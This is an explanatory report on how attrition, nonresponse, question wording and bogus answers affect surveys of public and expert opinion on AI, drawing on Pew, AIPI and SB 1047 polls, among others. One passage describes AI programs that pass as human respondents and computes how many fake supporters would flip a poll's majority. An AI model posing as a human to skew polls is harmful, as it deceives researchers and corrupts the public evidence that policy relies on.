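The clearest example of a check on leavers is a study of office workers, though it is not about extinction. In 2025 the North Carolina Department of Transportation gave about 175 employees access to Microsoft 365 Copilot, an AI assistant, for eight weeks. All of them had to fill in a survey first, so everyone answered the first round. Shoghli, Banani Ardecani and Mohamadi Hezaveh (2026) report in *Persona Migration and Expectation Recalibration in Generative AI Adoption* that 133 of them, or 76 percent, also answered at the end.

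| First score, on a scale of 1 to 5 | 133 who answered twice | 42 who answered once |
|---|---|---|
| Expected usefulness | 3.82 | 3.97 |
| Expected ease of use | 3.57 | 3.68 |
| Intention to use it | 3.76 | 3.71 |
| Trust | 3.20 | 3.33 |

None of the differences was statistically significant, and the researchers concluded that attrition was largely random. That conclusion is a bit too strong, because with only 42 leavers, the difference in expected usefulness has a margin of error of about 0.22 points, so the leavers could have started out noticeably more enthusiastic. But the observed gap has little effect on the average. Leavers were 24 percent of the group, so their absence lowers the first-round score by only 0.24 × 0.15, or 0.04 points.

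By the end of the pilot, the average score for usefulness had fallen by 0.23 points among the 124 people in the final analysis, which excluded nine who gave the same answer to every question in at least one survey. Comparing the first answers of those who stayed and those who left can't show whether the leavers were equally disappointed, because any disappointment came later. Someone who gave up on Copilot in week three might also have skipped the survey about it, in which case the true fall was larger. For the overall average not to have fallen, the 42 leavers would have to have raised their scores by about 0.7 points, from 3.97 to nearly 4.7 out of 5, which seems very unlikely for people who didn't return the survey.

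The method would work equally well for a panel on AI risk, but the finding that leavers resembled stayers wouldn't carry over. The participants were employees in a workplace pilot, and their reasons for skipping a form probably had little to do with their views on AI.

### The loss of a resistant voice

In a very small panel, one departure can remove a point of view. Meng, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *From Prefabricated Content to Situated Generation*, interviewed staff at Chinese science museums once a year about the use of generative AI in exhibits. The panel had 23 people in 2023 and 22, 21 and 19 in the following years. Three people left because they had changed careers and one left for family reasons. Both of the panel's collection researchers were among those who left. One of them had been among the strongest opponents of AI in the first round, and had asked who would be accountable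 for each sentence if AI wrote the museum's labels.

Participants in the later interviews were more accepting of AI. Meng and colleagues warn that the loss of the collection researchers may have contributed to this, and that their results don't show a stable group becoming more accepting.

Simple arithmetic suggests that attrition contributed little to the change in opinion. The study doesn't count opponents, but it describes open resistance across the 2023 interviews. If 20 of the 23 people were resistant, including all four who left, and nobody who stayed had changed their mind, 16 of the remaining 19 would still have been resistant. The share would have fallen only from 87 to 84 percent. Any large decline must therefore have come mostly from people who stayed and changed their minds. One museum director, for example, said in 2023 that AI should not be integrated into museums at all, and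 by 2025 called its contribution to some kinds of exhibit "undeniable".

Meng and colleagues could trace that change because they compared each person's interviews across the years as well as looking at the group. They acknowledge that the annual interviews may have encouraged participants to pay more attention to AI or to tell a neat story of personal growth. The study had 23 participants, recruited through professional contacts and referrals, so it can illustrate how attrition works but not how often it distorts surveys about AI.

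## Pew's surveys of the American public and of AI experts

In a Pew Research Center survey in June 2026, 52 percent of Americans said they were more concerned than excited about the growing use of AI in daily life, and 9 percent said they were more excited than concerned, according to a summary by SSRS, the company that runs Pew's survey panel. Pew reports a response rate of 86 percent among panel members, but only 3 percent when counting everyone it had tried to recruit to the panel. With 97 percent of those people missing and 52 percent so close to half, the claim that most Americans are mainly concerned could be wrong. The claim that concerned people far outnumber excited ones is much safer, because concerned people would have to be almost six times as likely to take part as excited ones for the two groups to be the same size in the population.

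### How the American Trends Panel works

Pew's panel has roughly 10,000 members, and nobody can volunteer for it. As Pew Research Center's *The American Trends Panel* explains, Pew draws a random sample of homes each year from the US Postal Service's list of addresses. It writes to each household and asks the adult with the next birthday to complete a survey. At the end of that survey, Pew invites the person to join the panel. (Until 2017 it recruited through random phone calls.)

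Pew usually sends one or two surveys a month, many of them to only part of the panel. It paid members $5 to $20 for the June 2026 survey, depending on how hard their group is to reach.

Pew has changed how it surveys people without internet access several times. From 2014 to 2016 it mailed them paper questionnaires, and from 2016 to early 2024 it gave them tablets and data plans. Since mid-2024, new members have been able to choose to answer online or by phone with an interviewer.

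Pew eventually removes panel members who ignore several surveys in a row or skip a yearly survey about their own circumstances. It also removes some members because their groups are overrepresented. In 2021 it planned to drop about 2,500 of its 13,500 members for this reason, mostly highly educated people who leaned Democratic.

### Multiplying out the response rate

Pew Research Center's *Methodology* (2026) gives the rate at each stage for the June survey. The last column applies those rates to 1,000 people asked to take the recruitment survey.

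| Stage | Rate | People left |
|---|---|---|
| Answered the recruitment survey | 12% | 120 |
| Agreed to join the panel | 74% | 89 |
| Still active in June 2026 | 40% | 36 |
| Answered the June survey | 86% | 31 |

The cumulative response rate is the product of the four:

0.12 × 0.74 × 0.40 × 0.86 = 3.1 percent

The 86 percent is 3,488 of the 4,069 members Pew invited. Of the other 581, 413 never logged on or never picked up the phone, 118 answered no questions, and 48 left partway through. Pew discarded the remaining two members' answers for poor quality.

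Pew's other recent AI surveys have similar figures. Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues (2026), in *Methodology*, report 87 percent and 3 percent for a February 2026 survey. McClain, Kennedy and colleagues (2025), in *How the U.S. Public and AI Experts View Artificial Intelligence*, compared the public with AI experts using an August 2024 survey, for which the figures were 91 percent and 3 percent.

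Low cumulative rates are normal for probability panels. *Survey Experience and Nonresponse in an Online Probability Panel* (Kostadintcheva, Kuha and Sturgis, 2025) examines a British panel that recruits mainly by asking people to complete an online survey. In 2021, 10 percent of the people asked completed it, and 85.5 percent of those who did joined the panel. On average, half of the members invited to a survey answered it, for a cumulative rate of about 4 percent.

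At the third stage of Pew's calculation, 60 percent of the people who agreed to join the panel are no longer active. Pew found higher retention in a study of its panel, in which 78 percent of the members who answered a survey in 2016 were still answering in 2020. That study followed only people who were already active, whereas the calculation includes everyone who agreed to join, even those who never took a survey. For example, Pew recruited 5,338 people in the panel's first group, and only 4,266 of them ever took one. The members Pew retired presumably count as inactive too.

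Pew's cumulative response rate of 3 percent is much lower than the 15 percent AI Impacts got from researchers in 2023, but interest in AI can directly affect only the last stage of Pew's process, where 86 percent answer. People decide whether to join Pew's panel without knowing that it will later ask about AI, whereas AI Impacts named its topic in its invitation. Even if none of the 581 panel members who didn't answer in June were mainly concerned, the mainly concerned share of everyone invited would be about 45 percent.

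The first three stages could introduce far more error. Without any assumptions about the missing 97 percent, the true share of Americans who are mainly concerned could be anywhere from 2 to 99 percent.

### Why news reports give neither figure

Journalists probably leave out both response rates because Pew's own summaries do. *Americans Are Open to AI in Healthcare* (Yam, Kikuchi and Pasquini, 2026) uses the same June survey. Its summary of the method gives the dates and the number of respondents, and says that all of them belong to the panel and that the survey "represents the views of the full U.S. adult population". The response rates are in a separate methodology document. A reporter can easily shorten that summary to "nationally representative", the phrase The Next Web (2026) used for the panel in its coverage of Pew's February survey.

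Either rate alone would also mislead readers, because 86 percent makes the survey look almost complete and 3 percent makes it look worthless.

"Nationally representative" means that Pew selected people at random and weighted their answers. The term applies even if no one has checked whether people who declined to join have the same opinions about AI as those who joined.

### Which groups are missing

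Pew weights its surveys by traits including age, sex, education, race, region, religion, party, volunteering and how often people use the internet. Pew's 2012 study found that volunteers were heavily overrepresented among respondents. By 2026 Pew was also weighting by whether people had voted in 2024 and for whom. The table shows how having too few people from various groups would affect the reported level of concern if Pew didn't correct for it.

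| Group in short supply | Effect on reported concern | Does Pew weight for it? |
|---|---|---|
| People with less education | Too low | Yes |
| Young adults | Too high in 2024, possibly too low in 2026 | Yes |
| Republicans | Too low until about 2024, none in 2025 | Yes |
| Non-voters | Unclear | Yes |
| People who are offline | Too low | Partly, through internet use |
| Internet users who avoid online surveys | Probably too low | No |
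| People who distrust institutions | Probably too low | No |

Pew's study of its panel found that younger and less educated members were more likely to leave between 2016 and 2020. *Latent Profiles of AI Risk Perception* (Rafe, Baitullah and Das, 2026) reviews earlier surveys in which people with less formal education tended to be more concerned about AI. Losing less educated members would therefore make the public seem less worried than it is. Weighting by education corrects for this as long as the members who left have similar views on AI to equally educated members who stayed.

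The effect of losing young panel members may have reversed. In August 2024, 39 percent of adults under 30 were more concerned than excited, compared with 59 percent of those aged 65 and over, so a shortage of young people would have made the public look more concerned than it was. *Young adults in the U.S. are increasingly wary of AI* (Park, 2026) reports that concern among the young has been rising. *How opinions and use of AI differ by age* (McClain, 2026) found that young adults were the most likely to expect AI to be bad for society and for themselves. That finding comes from a different question, so it doesn't prove that the age gap on the question about concern and excitement has also reversed.

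Participation in the panel differs little by political party. In the four years after the 2016 election, 22 percent of Trump voters left the panel, compared with 19 percent of other voters. This difference disappeared when Pew compared voters of similar age, race and education. Among registered voters at the addresses Pew sampled in 2020, 12 percent of Republicans and 13 percent of Democrats joined the panel.

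A large party imbalance in the sample would now hardly affect the results on concern about AI, because Republicans and Democrats are about equally concerned. *Both Republicans and Democrats are more concerned than excited about AI* (2026), a blog's reprint of text from Pew, gives the shares who were more concerned than excited the previous June as 50 percent of Republicans and 51 percent of Democrats. If the survey had 10 points too few Republicans, the error would be a tenth of a point. Republicans were more concerned than Democrats in earlier years, so the same imbalance would have caused a larger error then.

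### Checking panels against known facts

Probability panels do fairly well on questions with known answers. Pew Research Center's *Opt-in samples are about half as accurate as probability-based panels* compared three such panels, including Pew's own, with 28 figures from government sources in 2021. The panels were off by an average of 2.6 percentage points, and by less than 2 points on about half of the figures.

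The only large error that all three panels shared was overstating turnout in the 2020 presidential election, by 8 or 9 points even after weighting by volunteering and voter registration. Politically active people were still overrepresented among the respondents.

If the share of people mainly concerned about AI differed by 10 points between voters and non-voters, a 9-point surplus of voters would cause an error of 0.9 points. Pew's newer weighting by actual turnout should remove most of that error.

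Nobody can run the same test on Pew's main AI result, and attitudes to technology may be more closely related to joining an online panel than the traits in the benchmark study, such as employment and health, are.

### Trust and comfort with technology

Pew notes that social trust has long affected who takes part in surveys. Distrust is a plausible reason both to ignore a letter from a polling organisation and to worry about what companies and governments will do with AI. Suppose half of Americans distrust institutions and 60 percent of them are mainly concerned about AI, compared with 44 percent of everyone else. The true average is 52 percent. If distrustful people are half as likely to end up in the survey, they make up only a third of respondents, and the survey finds

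(1 × 60 + 2 × 44) ÷ 3 = 49 percent

Weighting by age or party won't correct this if distrustful people are spread evenly across those groups.

Comfort with technology could have a similar effect. Before weighting, 55 percent of the people in Pew's June survey used AI chatbots. If the weighted survey overstated chatbot use by 10 points, and people who don't use chatbots were 20 points more likely to be mainly concerned, the survey would understate the share who are mainly concerned by 2 points. Weighting by how often people go online helps only a little, because people who go online equally often can feel very differently about AI.

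There is direct evidence that people's relationship with technology affects whether they take part in surveys. In the German Internet Panel, Herzing and Blom (2019), in *The Influence of a Person's Digital Affinity on Unit Nonresponse and Attrition*, grouped people by how they used and felt about digital technology. The groups differed in how likely they were to respond at first and in how they dropped out later. They also voted differently, so these gaps could affect results on political questions.

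Other reasons for leaving a panel have less to do with AI. Kostadintcheva and colleagues followed 11,976 members of the British panel until each first missed a survey. Members were more likely to miss one after a long survey, a survey they hadn't enjoyed, or a long gap between invitations. Personality also had a strong effect. Pollsters don't weight by personality, but this would bias results on AI only if people whose personalities make them more likely to stay also have unusual views about AI.

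Some nonrespondents may be less worried about AI than respondents. People who refuse surveys because they take little interest in public affairs, for example, may not have thought about AI enough to be concerned. In the survey of US scientists, those who paid more attention to political news saw greater risks. If the same is true of the public, a panel with too many politically engaged people would overstate concern.

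### People who are offline

NORC, a research organisation at the University of Chicago, puts the share of Americans without internet between 7 percent, the share of adults who said in 2021 that they didn't use it, and 9.7 percent, the share of households that had no subscription that year. In Pew's June survey, 126 of the 3,488 respondents, or 3.6 percent, answered by phone. If they were the only offline people in the survey, Pew would have to count each of them about twice to reach 7 percent. Results for this group alone would have a margin of error of about 9 points.

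The British government's Centre for Data Ethics and Innovation added phone interviews to its *Public Attitudes to Data and Artificial Intelligence Tracker Survey* to reach people who don't use the internet, whom online panels leave out. According to the survey's documentation, this omission matters especially for a survey about AI. In the second round, the Centre surveyed more than 4,000 people online and 200 people with very low digital familiarity by phone.

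The people reached by phone were gloomier. In the third round, the Centre for Data Ethics and Innovation found that most of them expected AI's effect on society to be negative or neutral. Civil Service World's *DSIT survey on public's attitudes to AI reveals 'fears and concerns'* quotes a later finding that anxieties about data and AI were "more pronounced" among digitally disengaged people than among the wider online population. Leaving them out would therefore make the public look less worried. (Part of the difference could come from talking to an interviewer instead of filling in a form.)

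The small share of adults who are offline limits the error in the overall result. If 7 percent of adults are offline and they are 20 points more likely to be mainly concerned, a survey that missed all of them would understate concern by 1.4 points. Trends should be affected even less. In the third round, expectations of AI among people with very low digital familiarity had changed largely in line with those of the whole population.

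A larger group uses the internet but doesn't want to take surveys on it. Rembser (2026) reports that about 18 percent of people who joined a German panel in 2023 chose paper over online, although only 5 percent of Germans aged 18 to 74 are offline. The article *Does Including Internet Users in the Mail Mode Improve the Data Quality* gives privacy worries and a lack of digital confidence as possible reasons. Both could easily be correlated with worry about AI. If 13 percent of Americans were in this group, none of them joined Pew's panel, and they were 10 points more likely than other Americans to be mainly concerned about AI, the survey would underestimate the share of Americans who are mainly concerned by 1.3 points.

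Pew found that people who answered its first survey by mail were very hard to recruit to an online panel, so in 2021 it made a special effort that added several hundred of them. It also runs a separate yearly survey that people can answer by mail or online, and uses it to set the weights for party, religion and internet use. That survey had a response rate of 29 percent in 2020, and most people answered by mail. If Pew put its question about concern and excitement on both the panel and the yearly survey, it could see whether people who avoid online panels are more worried about AI.

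### Could the 52 percent be wrong?

The errors in these examples are between 1 and 3 points each, and most would make reported concern too low. They could add up, though some people would belong to several groups. A shortage of uninterested people among respondents would raise reported concern.

Pew gives the June survey a margin of error of 1.8 points. Nonresponse could plausibly double the uncertainty, so its finding of 52 percent doesn't establish that a majority of Americans are mainly concerned. The true share would be slightly below half if concerned people were just 1.1 times as likely as everyone else to take part, and almost 58 percent if they were 0.8 times as likely.

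Nonresponse could explain the entire lead of concerned people over excited ones only if concerned people were almost six times as likely to respond. None of the evidence on who joins or leaves the panel shows a difference close to that size.

The rise in concern is also fairly well established. In 2021, 37 percent of Americans were mainly concerned. For nonresponse alone to explain the increase to 52 percent, concerned people's response rate, relative to everyone else's, would have to be 1.8 times what it was in 2021. Pew has changed some of its methods since then, but the new phone option can't account for much of the increase. Even if all of the 3.6 percent who answered by phone had been mainly concerned, they would have added less than 2 points.

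### How Gallup and NORC recruit their panels

Gallup and the AP-NORC Center, a partnership between the Associated Press and NORC, also use standing panels for their polls of Americans. Pew Research Center (2015) described how both panels worked at the time. Gallup's panel had about 60,000 members, recruited through random phone calls and from postal addresses. Most answered online, and some by mail or phone. NORC was building its AmeriSpeak panel by mail, email, phone and home visits, and usually phoned members without internet access.

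For its *AI Adoption Report* (2026), NORC used AmeriSpeak to survey Americans three times in 2025 about how they used AI. Roser (2026) reports in *No matter how you ask, more Americans are negative than positive* that only 9 percent of people in Gallup's recent survey had a positive view of AI, the same share as in Pew's.

Recruitment method can greatly affect the cumulative response rate. When the British panel recruited in 2019, 36 percent of people responded to home visits and 7 percent to a request to go online. NORC's visits may therefore bring in people who would throw away a letter from Pew. But a fair comparison of the three panels requires multiplying the rates at the same stages for each, because a panel that recruits well can still lose its members quickly.

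### The survey of 1,013 AI experts

McClain and colleagues compared the public's answers from August 2024 with those of 1,013 AI experts in the United States. Pew had no list of AI experts, so it made one from the authors and speakers at 21 conferences in 2023 and 2024. The conferences included major research meetings such as NeurIPS, business events, and conferences on ethics and policy. Including the ethics conferences partly answers Margaret Mitchell's complaint that AI Impacts had left out people who work on AI ethics.

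Pew identified 8,377 people and found email addresses for 7,933 of them. The response rate was 12 percent by the strictest AAPOR definition, which here includes the people without a known email address. Almost all of the rest never opened the survey, and only 41 refused or quit partway.

The first 600 invitations, sent in August, produced very few answers. Pew waited until the academic year had started and rewrote the invitation to "emphasize topic salience". Under leverage-salience theory, the new wording could increase the bias. Pew also tested a $25 gift card on 400 people and then offered it to everyone, which should have reduced the bias.

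Pew limits its conclusions from its expert survey more carefully than most surveys of AI researchers do. It describes the results as "only representative of the views of experts who responded to the survey". Pew explains that it can weight its surveys of the public because it knows the makeup of the adult population. No such figures exist for AI experts, so it left their answers unweighted.

Some of the differences between experts and the public are very large. The last column of the table shows the relative response rate, k, needed to erase each difference if the public's figure were correct. Here k compares the response rate of experts who gave the more optimistic answer with that of all other experts.

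| View | Experts | Public | k needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI is extremely or very likely to make people more productive | 74% | 17% | 14 |
| AI is more likely to benefit than harm them personally | 76% | 24% | 10 |
| More excited than concerned | 47% | 11% | 7 |
| AI will have a positive effect on the country | 56% | 17% | 6 |
| AI will lead to fewer jobs | 39% | 64% | 2.8 |
| AI is extremely or very likely to cause major harm to humans | 20% | 35% | 2.2 |

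The widest gap is on productivity. Taking the public's share as the true one and solving the two-group formula for k gives

k = (0.74 ÷ 0.26) ÷ (0.17 ÷ 0.83) ≈ 14

If only 17 percent of all the experts on Pew's list expected a large gain in productivity, then with an overall response rate of 12 percent, about 53 percent of the experts with this view would have to have answered, compared with 4 percent of the others. Only 9 percent of the nonrespondents could hold this view, compared with 74 percent of respondents. Even if the survey of the public was just as biased in the opposite direction, each survey would need a k of 3.7 to account for the whole gap. The gap between experts and the public is real, though its exact size is uncertain.

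The gender mix of the experts explains only a small part of the gap between them and the public. Men made up 74 percent of the expert respondents and were much more likely than women to think AI would be good for the country (63 versus 36 percent). If half of the experts had been women, the overall figure would have been about 50 percent instead of 56, still almost three times the public's 17 percent.

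The smallest gap in the table is on the question closest to the debate about AI risk. Experts were less likely than the public to expect major harm to humans, but a k of 2.2 would remove the difference. That is larger than the effect of topic interest in the 2004 experiment, but smaller than some effects in Pew's 2012 study. The question didn't define major harm, so the answers don't show how many experts expect extinction.

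Experts and the public largely agreed about control and regulation. In both groups, more people worried that the government would regulate AI too little than too much. About 57 percent of experts and 55 percent of the public wanted more control over how AI is used in their own lives.

This agreement is more sensitive to nonresponse than the gap on productivity is. If experts who wanted more control were 1.5 times as likely to answer as other experts, the true share of experts who wanted more control would be 47 percent, 8 points below the public's. The mix of employers could also matter, because two thirds of respondents worked at universities and only a fifth at private companies. Sixty percent of university experts had little or no confidence in companies to develop AI responsibly, compared with 39 percent of those at companies. If the two groups had been the same size, their combined share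 with little or no confidence would have been about 50 percent instead of 55.

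## Opt-in polls used to show that voters want AI slowed or regulated

Many polls that campaigners cite in AI policy debates use opt-in panels, whose members sign up to take surveys for small rewards. Pew and NORC instead recruit from random addresses. The AI Policy Institute (AIPI), a think tank that campaigns for AI regulation, has published online polls since 2023. In the first, 72 percent of American voters preferred slowing AI development and 8 percent preferred speeding it up.

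Polls of random samples have since found similar majorities who think AI is developing too fast, so an unusual group of volunteers is unlikely to explain AIPI's result. Polls about particular bills are much less reliable. In August 2024, two online polls of California voters, taken less than a week apart, put support for the same bill at 65 percent and 28 percent. Most of the gap probably came from differences in the questions.

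### AIPI's first polls

YouGov surveyed 1,001 voters online for AIPI in July 2023. According to AIPI's release *Poll Shows Overwhelming Concern About Risks From AI as New Institute Launches*, 62 percent were mainly concerned about AI and 21 percent mainly excited, and 76 percent believed it could eventually threaten the existence of the human race. The release gives the share who thought AI could accidentally cause a catastrophe as 83 percent in the summary but 86 percent in the list of findings.

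AIPI wrote that it wanted to "pressure lawmakers to take action" and planned to use polling to build relationships with them. The press reported the results at once, and The Hill's *Majority of Americans are concerned about rapidly developing AI* repeated the 72 and 76 percent figures. Later AIPI polls covered more specific policies. In one, 64 percent of voters supported American rules similar to the European Union's AI Act. An advocacy group can run a sound poll, but it also chooses the questions and decides which answers to publicise.

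Other polls from 2023 show how much results depend on the question. AI Impacts lists one by Public First in which 33 percent wanted to slow AI development, 11 percent wanted to accelerate it and 39 percent wanted to continue at around the same pace. In a poll by Data for Progress, 56 percent agreed with a message in favour of slowing AI and 35 percent with a message against slowing it. *AI policy insights from the AIMS survey* reports that 49 percent of respondents thought AI development was too fast, 30 percent thought the pace was fine and 2.5 percent thought it was too slow.

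Support for slowing AI therefore ranged from 33 to 72 percent within a year. Selection alone could explain that range only if people who wanted a slowdown were about five times as overrepresented in AIPI's poll as in Public First's. A middle option, which lets people say they are content with the current pace, is a much simpler explanation. Even with that option, three times as many people chose slowing AI as chose accelerating it.

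### Why an opt-in poll has no response rate

To calculate a response rate, pollsters need to know how many people they invited. Pew Research Center's *Comparing Two Types of Online Survey Samples* (2023) explains that companies find opt-in respondents through ads on social media and search engines, websites that offer rewards, and panels that anyone can join. Some polls combine several of these sources. Although a panel company could count the members who ignored an invitation, nobody can tell how many people saw an ad and never signed up.

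Nonresponse is easy to overlook in opt-in polls because they have no response rate to publish. The 2024 New York Times/Siena poll had a response rate of about 1.4 percent, which looks alarming. An opt-in poll can look more complete by comparison, although most voters have never joined a panel.

Opt-in polls do usually publish a margin of error. For a random sample of n people, the standard 95 percent margin is at most

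0.98 ÷ √n

For 1,005 people, the formula gives a margin of error of 3.09 points, exactly the margin published for the California poll that found 28 percent support. The formula does not account for weighting.

AIPI's first California poll, in July 2024, had 1,000 respondents and a published margin of error of 5.2 points. A simple random sample of that size would have a margin of 3.1 points. The difference is presumably an allowance for weighting, which makes results less stable. A margin of 5.2 points corresponds to a random sample of about 355 people. AIPI (2024) weighted the poll by education, gender, race, 2020 election results and "survey engagement", which presumably means how readily people take surveys. Even the wider margin is accurate only if, after weighting, people on web panels have the same opinions as similar people who never joined one.

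Meng's formula shows how little it takes to break that assumption. California has about 22 million registered voters, so 1,000 respondents are a tiny fraction of them. If the correlation between taking the poll and supporting the bill were just 0.001, and 59 percent of respondents supported it, the error would be

0.001 × √22,000 × 0.49 ≈ 7 points

That is larger than the published margin, and the poll's own data couldn't reveal it.

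### Rival polls on California's Senate Bill 1047

Senate Bill 1047 (SB 1047), written by state senator Scott Wiener, would have required developers who spent more than $100 million training an AI model to make safety plans to prevent mass casualties or damage. The legislature passed it in August 2024, and Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it the following month.

Supporters and opponents of SB 1047 both used polls. The lobbying arm of the Center for AI Safety, which co-sponsored the bill, commissioned David Binder Research's *California Likely Voter Survey*. AIPI ran a series of polls, and Future of Life Institute's *Poll Shows Broad Popularity of CA SB1047 to Regulate AI* (2024) promoted the first of them while the bill was in the legislature. Shortly before the final votes, the California Chamber of Commerce promoted a poll by the firm Bold Decision, described in Rosenblatt's *California Statewide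 Survey regarding AI* (2024). Finally, AIPI worked with Dean Ball, a researcher sceptical of AI regulation, on the questions for a new poll.

| Poll | Dates in 2024 | Sample | Support | Oppose |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| David Binder Research | 18–22 May | 800 likely voters, from the voter file | 77% | Not given |
| AIPI | 9 July | 1,000 voters, from web panels | 59% | 20% |
| AIPI | 4–5 August | 1,000 voters, online | 65% | 25% |
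| Bold Decision | 9–12 August | 1,005 likely voters, online | 28% | 46% |
| AIPI with Ball | 13–14 September | 1,018 likely voters, from web panels | 62% | 25% |

Bold Decision's respondents first read that AI could create up to 11 million jobs in California within five years. They then read that SB 1047 would set up a new regulatory agency, that "small startup companies" might have to pay "tens of millions of dollars in fines" for not following orders from "state bureaucrats", and that companies might leave the state. The question included no argument for the bill and no mention of safety tests or catastrophes.

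Wiener told The American Prospect that the question described "a made-up bill no one is authoring". The Chamber replied that the wording came directly from the bill's text on financial penalties. But the bill would have affected a small startup only if it spent more than $100 million training a model. The Chamber's result appeared in Politico's California newsletter before the Chamber published the full poll.

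David Binder Research's question leaned the other way. Respondents read that companies would have to test powerful AI systems and add reasonable safeguards if the systems could, for example, shut down the power grid or help create biological weapons, but they read nothing about costs or objections. AIPI gave arguments from both sides, though its version of the opponents' case included the claim that supporters were "fear mongering", which some respondents may have found off-putting.

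### Wording or selection?

The two August polls offer the best comparison, because both firms interviewed about 1,000 voters online within nine days. AIPI found 2.6 supporters for every opponent, and Bold Decision found 0.61. If the questions made no difference, the ratio of supporters to opponents would have to have been inflated about four times as much by selection in AIPI's poll as in Bold Decision's:

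(65 ÷ 25) ÷ (28 ÷ 46) ≈ 4.3

That is very hard to believe for two online samples from the same state. Among people who took a side, 72 percent supported the bill in AIPI's poll and 38 percent in Bold Decision's. If the relative effect were 1.5, which is still substantial, selection would explain about 9 points of the 34-point gap, leaving 25 for the wording.

AIPI's July poll gives more direct evidence about wording, because the same 1,000 people answered every question:

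| Question | In favour |
|---|---|
| Require safety measures to prevent hazardous capabilities? | 74% |
| Support the bill, after reading both sides' arguments? | 59% |
| Should Newsom sign it? | 52% |
| Should your state representatives vote for it? | 47% |

Selection can't explain a 27-point range within one sample. The four questions are about different things, but a campaigner could quote the result of any of them as evidence of support for SB 1047.

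Ball's involvement removed much of the dispute over wording. The question he and AIPI agreed on described the bill's requirements and gave the opponents' argument first, which was that the bill could centralise power in the AI industry by harming open-source developers. Respondents supported the bill by 62 percent to 25, close to AIPI's own result in early August, so AIPI's earlier wording probably hadn't inflated support by much. But the respondents still came from web panels, so the new poll couldn't show whether people on those panels were unusually keen on regulation.

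The David Binder poll is some evidence that panel selection didn't produce the majorities in opt-in polls. It contacted people from the voter file by phone, email and text, so respondents didn't need to have joined a panel, and it still found 77 percent support. But its favourable question makes it a weak check on the size of the majority, and its summary gives no response rate. Each pollster could have separated the effects of wording and selection by asking a random half of its sample the other side's question.

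Supporters would have to have been 2.5 times as likely as opponents to end up in the joint poll's sample for the two groups to be equal in number among all likely voters. Overrepresentation of supporters by a factor of 1.6 would be enough to bring support below half of all voters, because 13 percent took neither side. Californians who read a balanced description of SB 1047 probably favoured it, but the exact share is uncertain.

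In August AIPI used its poll results to oppose amendments that the AI company Anthropic had proposed to the bill. 17 percent of respondents agreed with Anthropic that the bill should hold companies liable only after a catastrophe, and AIPI's director said there was an "undeniable public mandate" for the stronger version. Most respondents had probably never thought about when liability should begin, so the result is likely to be very sensitive to the question's wording. Legislators still amended the bill to meet many of Anthropic's concerns.

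Economic Security Project Action's *New YouGov National Poll Shows 80% Support for SB 1047* (2024) reports that 80 percent of the 1,136 registered voters polled across the country wanted Newsom to sign the bill, which the group's California affiliate co-sponsored. Most of the respondents couldn't vote in California, so their answers would have been a poor guide to what Californians wanted even with a perfect response rate.

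### Bogus answers

Some respondents to opt-in polls also answer insincerely. Pew Research Center tested three opt-in samples and a set of probability panels against the same 28 government figures. The opt-in samples were off by an average of 5.8 points, and the probability panels by 2.6. The opt-in samples overstated the share of adults who had received food stamps by 16 points. Their average error was about 11 points for adults under 30 and for Hispanic adults.

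Much of the error seems to come from people who click through surveys to collect the reward. About 8 percent of opt-in respondents answered "yes" to at least 10 of 16 unrelated questions, compared with 1 or 2 percent on the probability panels. Pew Research Center's *Online opt-in polls can produce misleading results* describes another test, in which 12 percent of opt-in respondents under 30 claimed to have a licence to operate a nuclear submarine.

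These answers can produce a striking but false finding. In December 2023, a YouGov poll for *The Economist* found that 20 percent of Americans under 30 agreed that the Holocaust was a myth. The result made international news, as Undark's *Survey Trolls, Opt-In Polls, and the New Era of Survey Science* (2024) recounts. When Pew asked its own panel the same question a month later, 3 percent agreed.

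In *A viral poll result got debunked. People are learning the wrong lesson*, the political scientist John Sides (2024) warned against dismissing all opt-in polls because of this case. He pointed out that opt-in polls were more accurate than probability polls in the 2020 presidential election and that YouGov's samples are better than most. He advised readers to judge each finding separately and to be wary of results about small groups and controversial topics.

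By that standard, AIPI's main results hold up fairly well. Bogus answers distort rare opinions most, and support for regulation isn't rare. Suppose 8 percent of AIPI's July 2024 sample chose "support" without reading the question. Support among the others would be

(59 − 8) ÷ 0.92 ≈ 55 percent

If they instead chose at random between "support", "oppose" and "not sure", it would be 61 percent. Support also didn't depend on the groups in which Pew found the most bogus answers. AIPI's breakdown shows 60 percent support among people aged 18 to 44, 59 percent among those 65 and over, and 60 percent among Latinos.

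The finding in AIPI's first poll that 8 percent wanted to speed up AI is more doubtful. If 8 percent of the sample answered at random and the question had three options, random answers would account for a third of the responses in favor of speeding up.

Weighting doesn't remove bogus answers. *Improving measurement error and representativeness in nonprobability surveys* (2024) notes that combining opt-in data with better samples makes the data more representative, but the methods for doing so assume that respondents answered accurately. Someone who lies about having a submarine licence may also lie about their age, and weighting by age could then increase the error.

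### Respondents who aren't people

AI has made this problem harder to detect. In 2025 the political scientist Sean Westwood showed that an AI program could take online surveys and pass as a human respondent, even on questions designed to catch bots. A careless person often gives inconsistent answers, but such a program can keep its invented age, job and opinions consistent.

A program could also give whatever answers its operator wants, which would make polls on disputed bills a tempting target. If 470 of 1,000 real respondents support a bill, adding 61 fake supporters creates a majority. Larger leads take more fake respondents to produce. In the joint poll on SB 1047, real supporters and opponents would be equal in number only if 37 percent of the sample were fake supporters.

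Probability panels are better protected because they recruit by mail, so a program can't simply sign up under thousands of names. But a panel member who wants the reward without the effort could still let an AI answer the survey.

### Breakoff and exclusions in a Swiss survey

Pollsters often report the size of the final sample but not how many people quit or failed a quality check. *Reduced AI Acceptance After the Generative AI Boom* (Baumann, Urman and colleagues, 2025) reports those numbers for two surveys of Swiss adults, one in early 2022, before the launch of ChatGPT, and one in summer 2023.

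| | 2022 | 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Started | 2,318 | 2,056 |
| Left before the end | 566 (24%) | 443 (22%) |
| Failed the attention check | 238 (10%) | 125 (6%) |
| Final sample | 1,514 (65%) | 1,488 (72%) |

The attention check looked like a question about favourite colours but instructed people to select both red and green. The article gives the 2023 failure rate as about 8 percent, which seems to be a share of the people who reached the end. The 2022 rate would be 14 percent on that basis. Excluding careless respondents improves the quality of the answers, but it also removes real people whose opinions may differ from those of people who read every instruction.

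Baumann and colleagues call their results representative. A survey company filled quotas for age, gender and language region, but almost half of the people in each final sample had a university degree. The company weighted the results for education, which matters because graduates were more accepting of AI. Other researchers use "representative" more loosely. In *Surveys Considered Harmful?*, Tahaei, Wilkinson and colleagues (2024) reviewed 44 papers with public surveys on AI and found that 14 claimed a representative sample, but did not use the term consistently.

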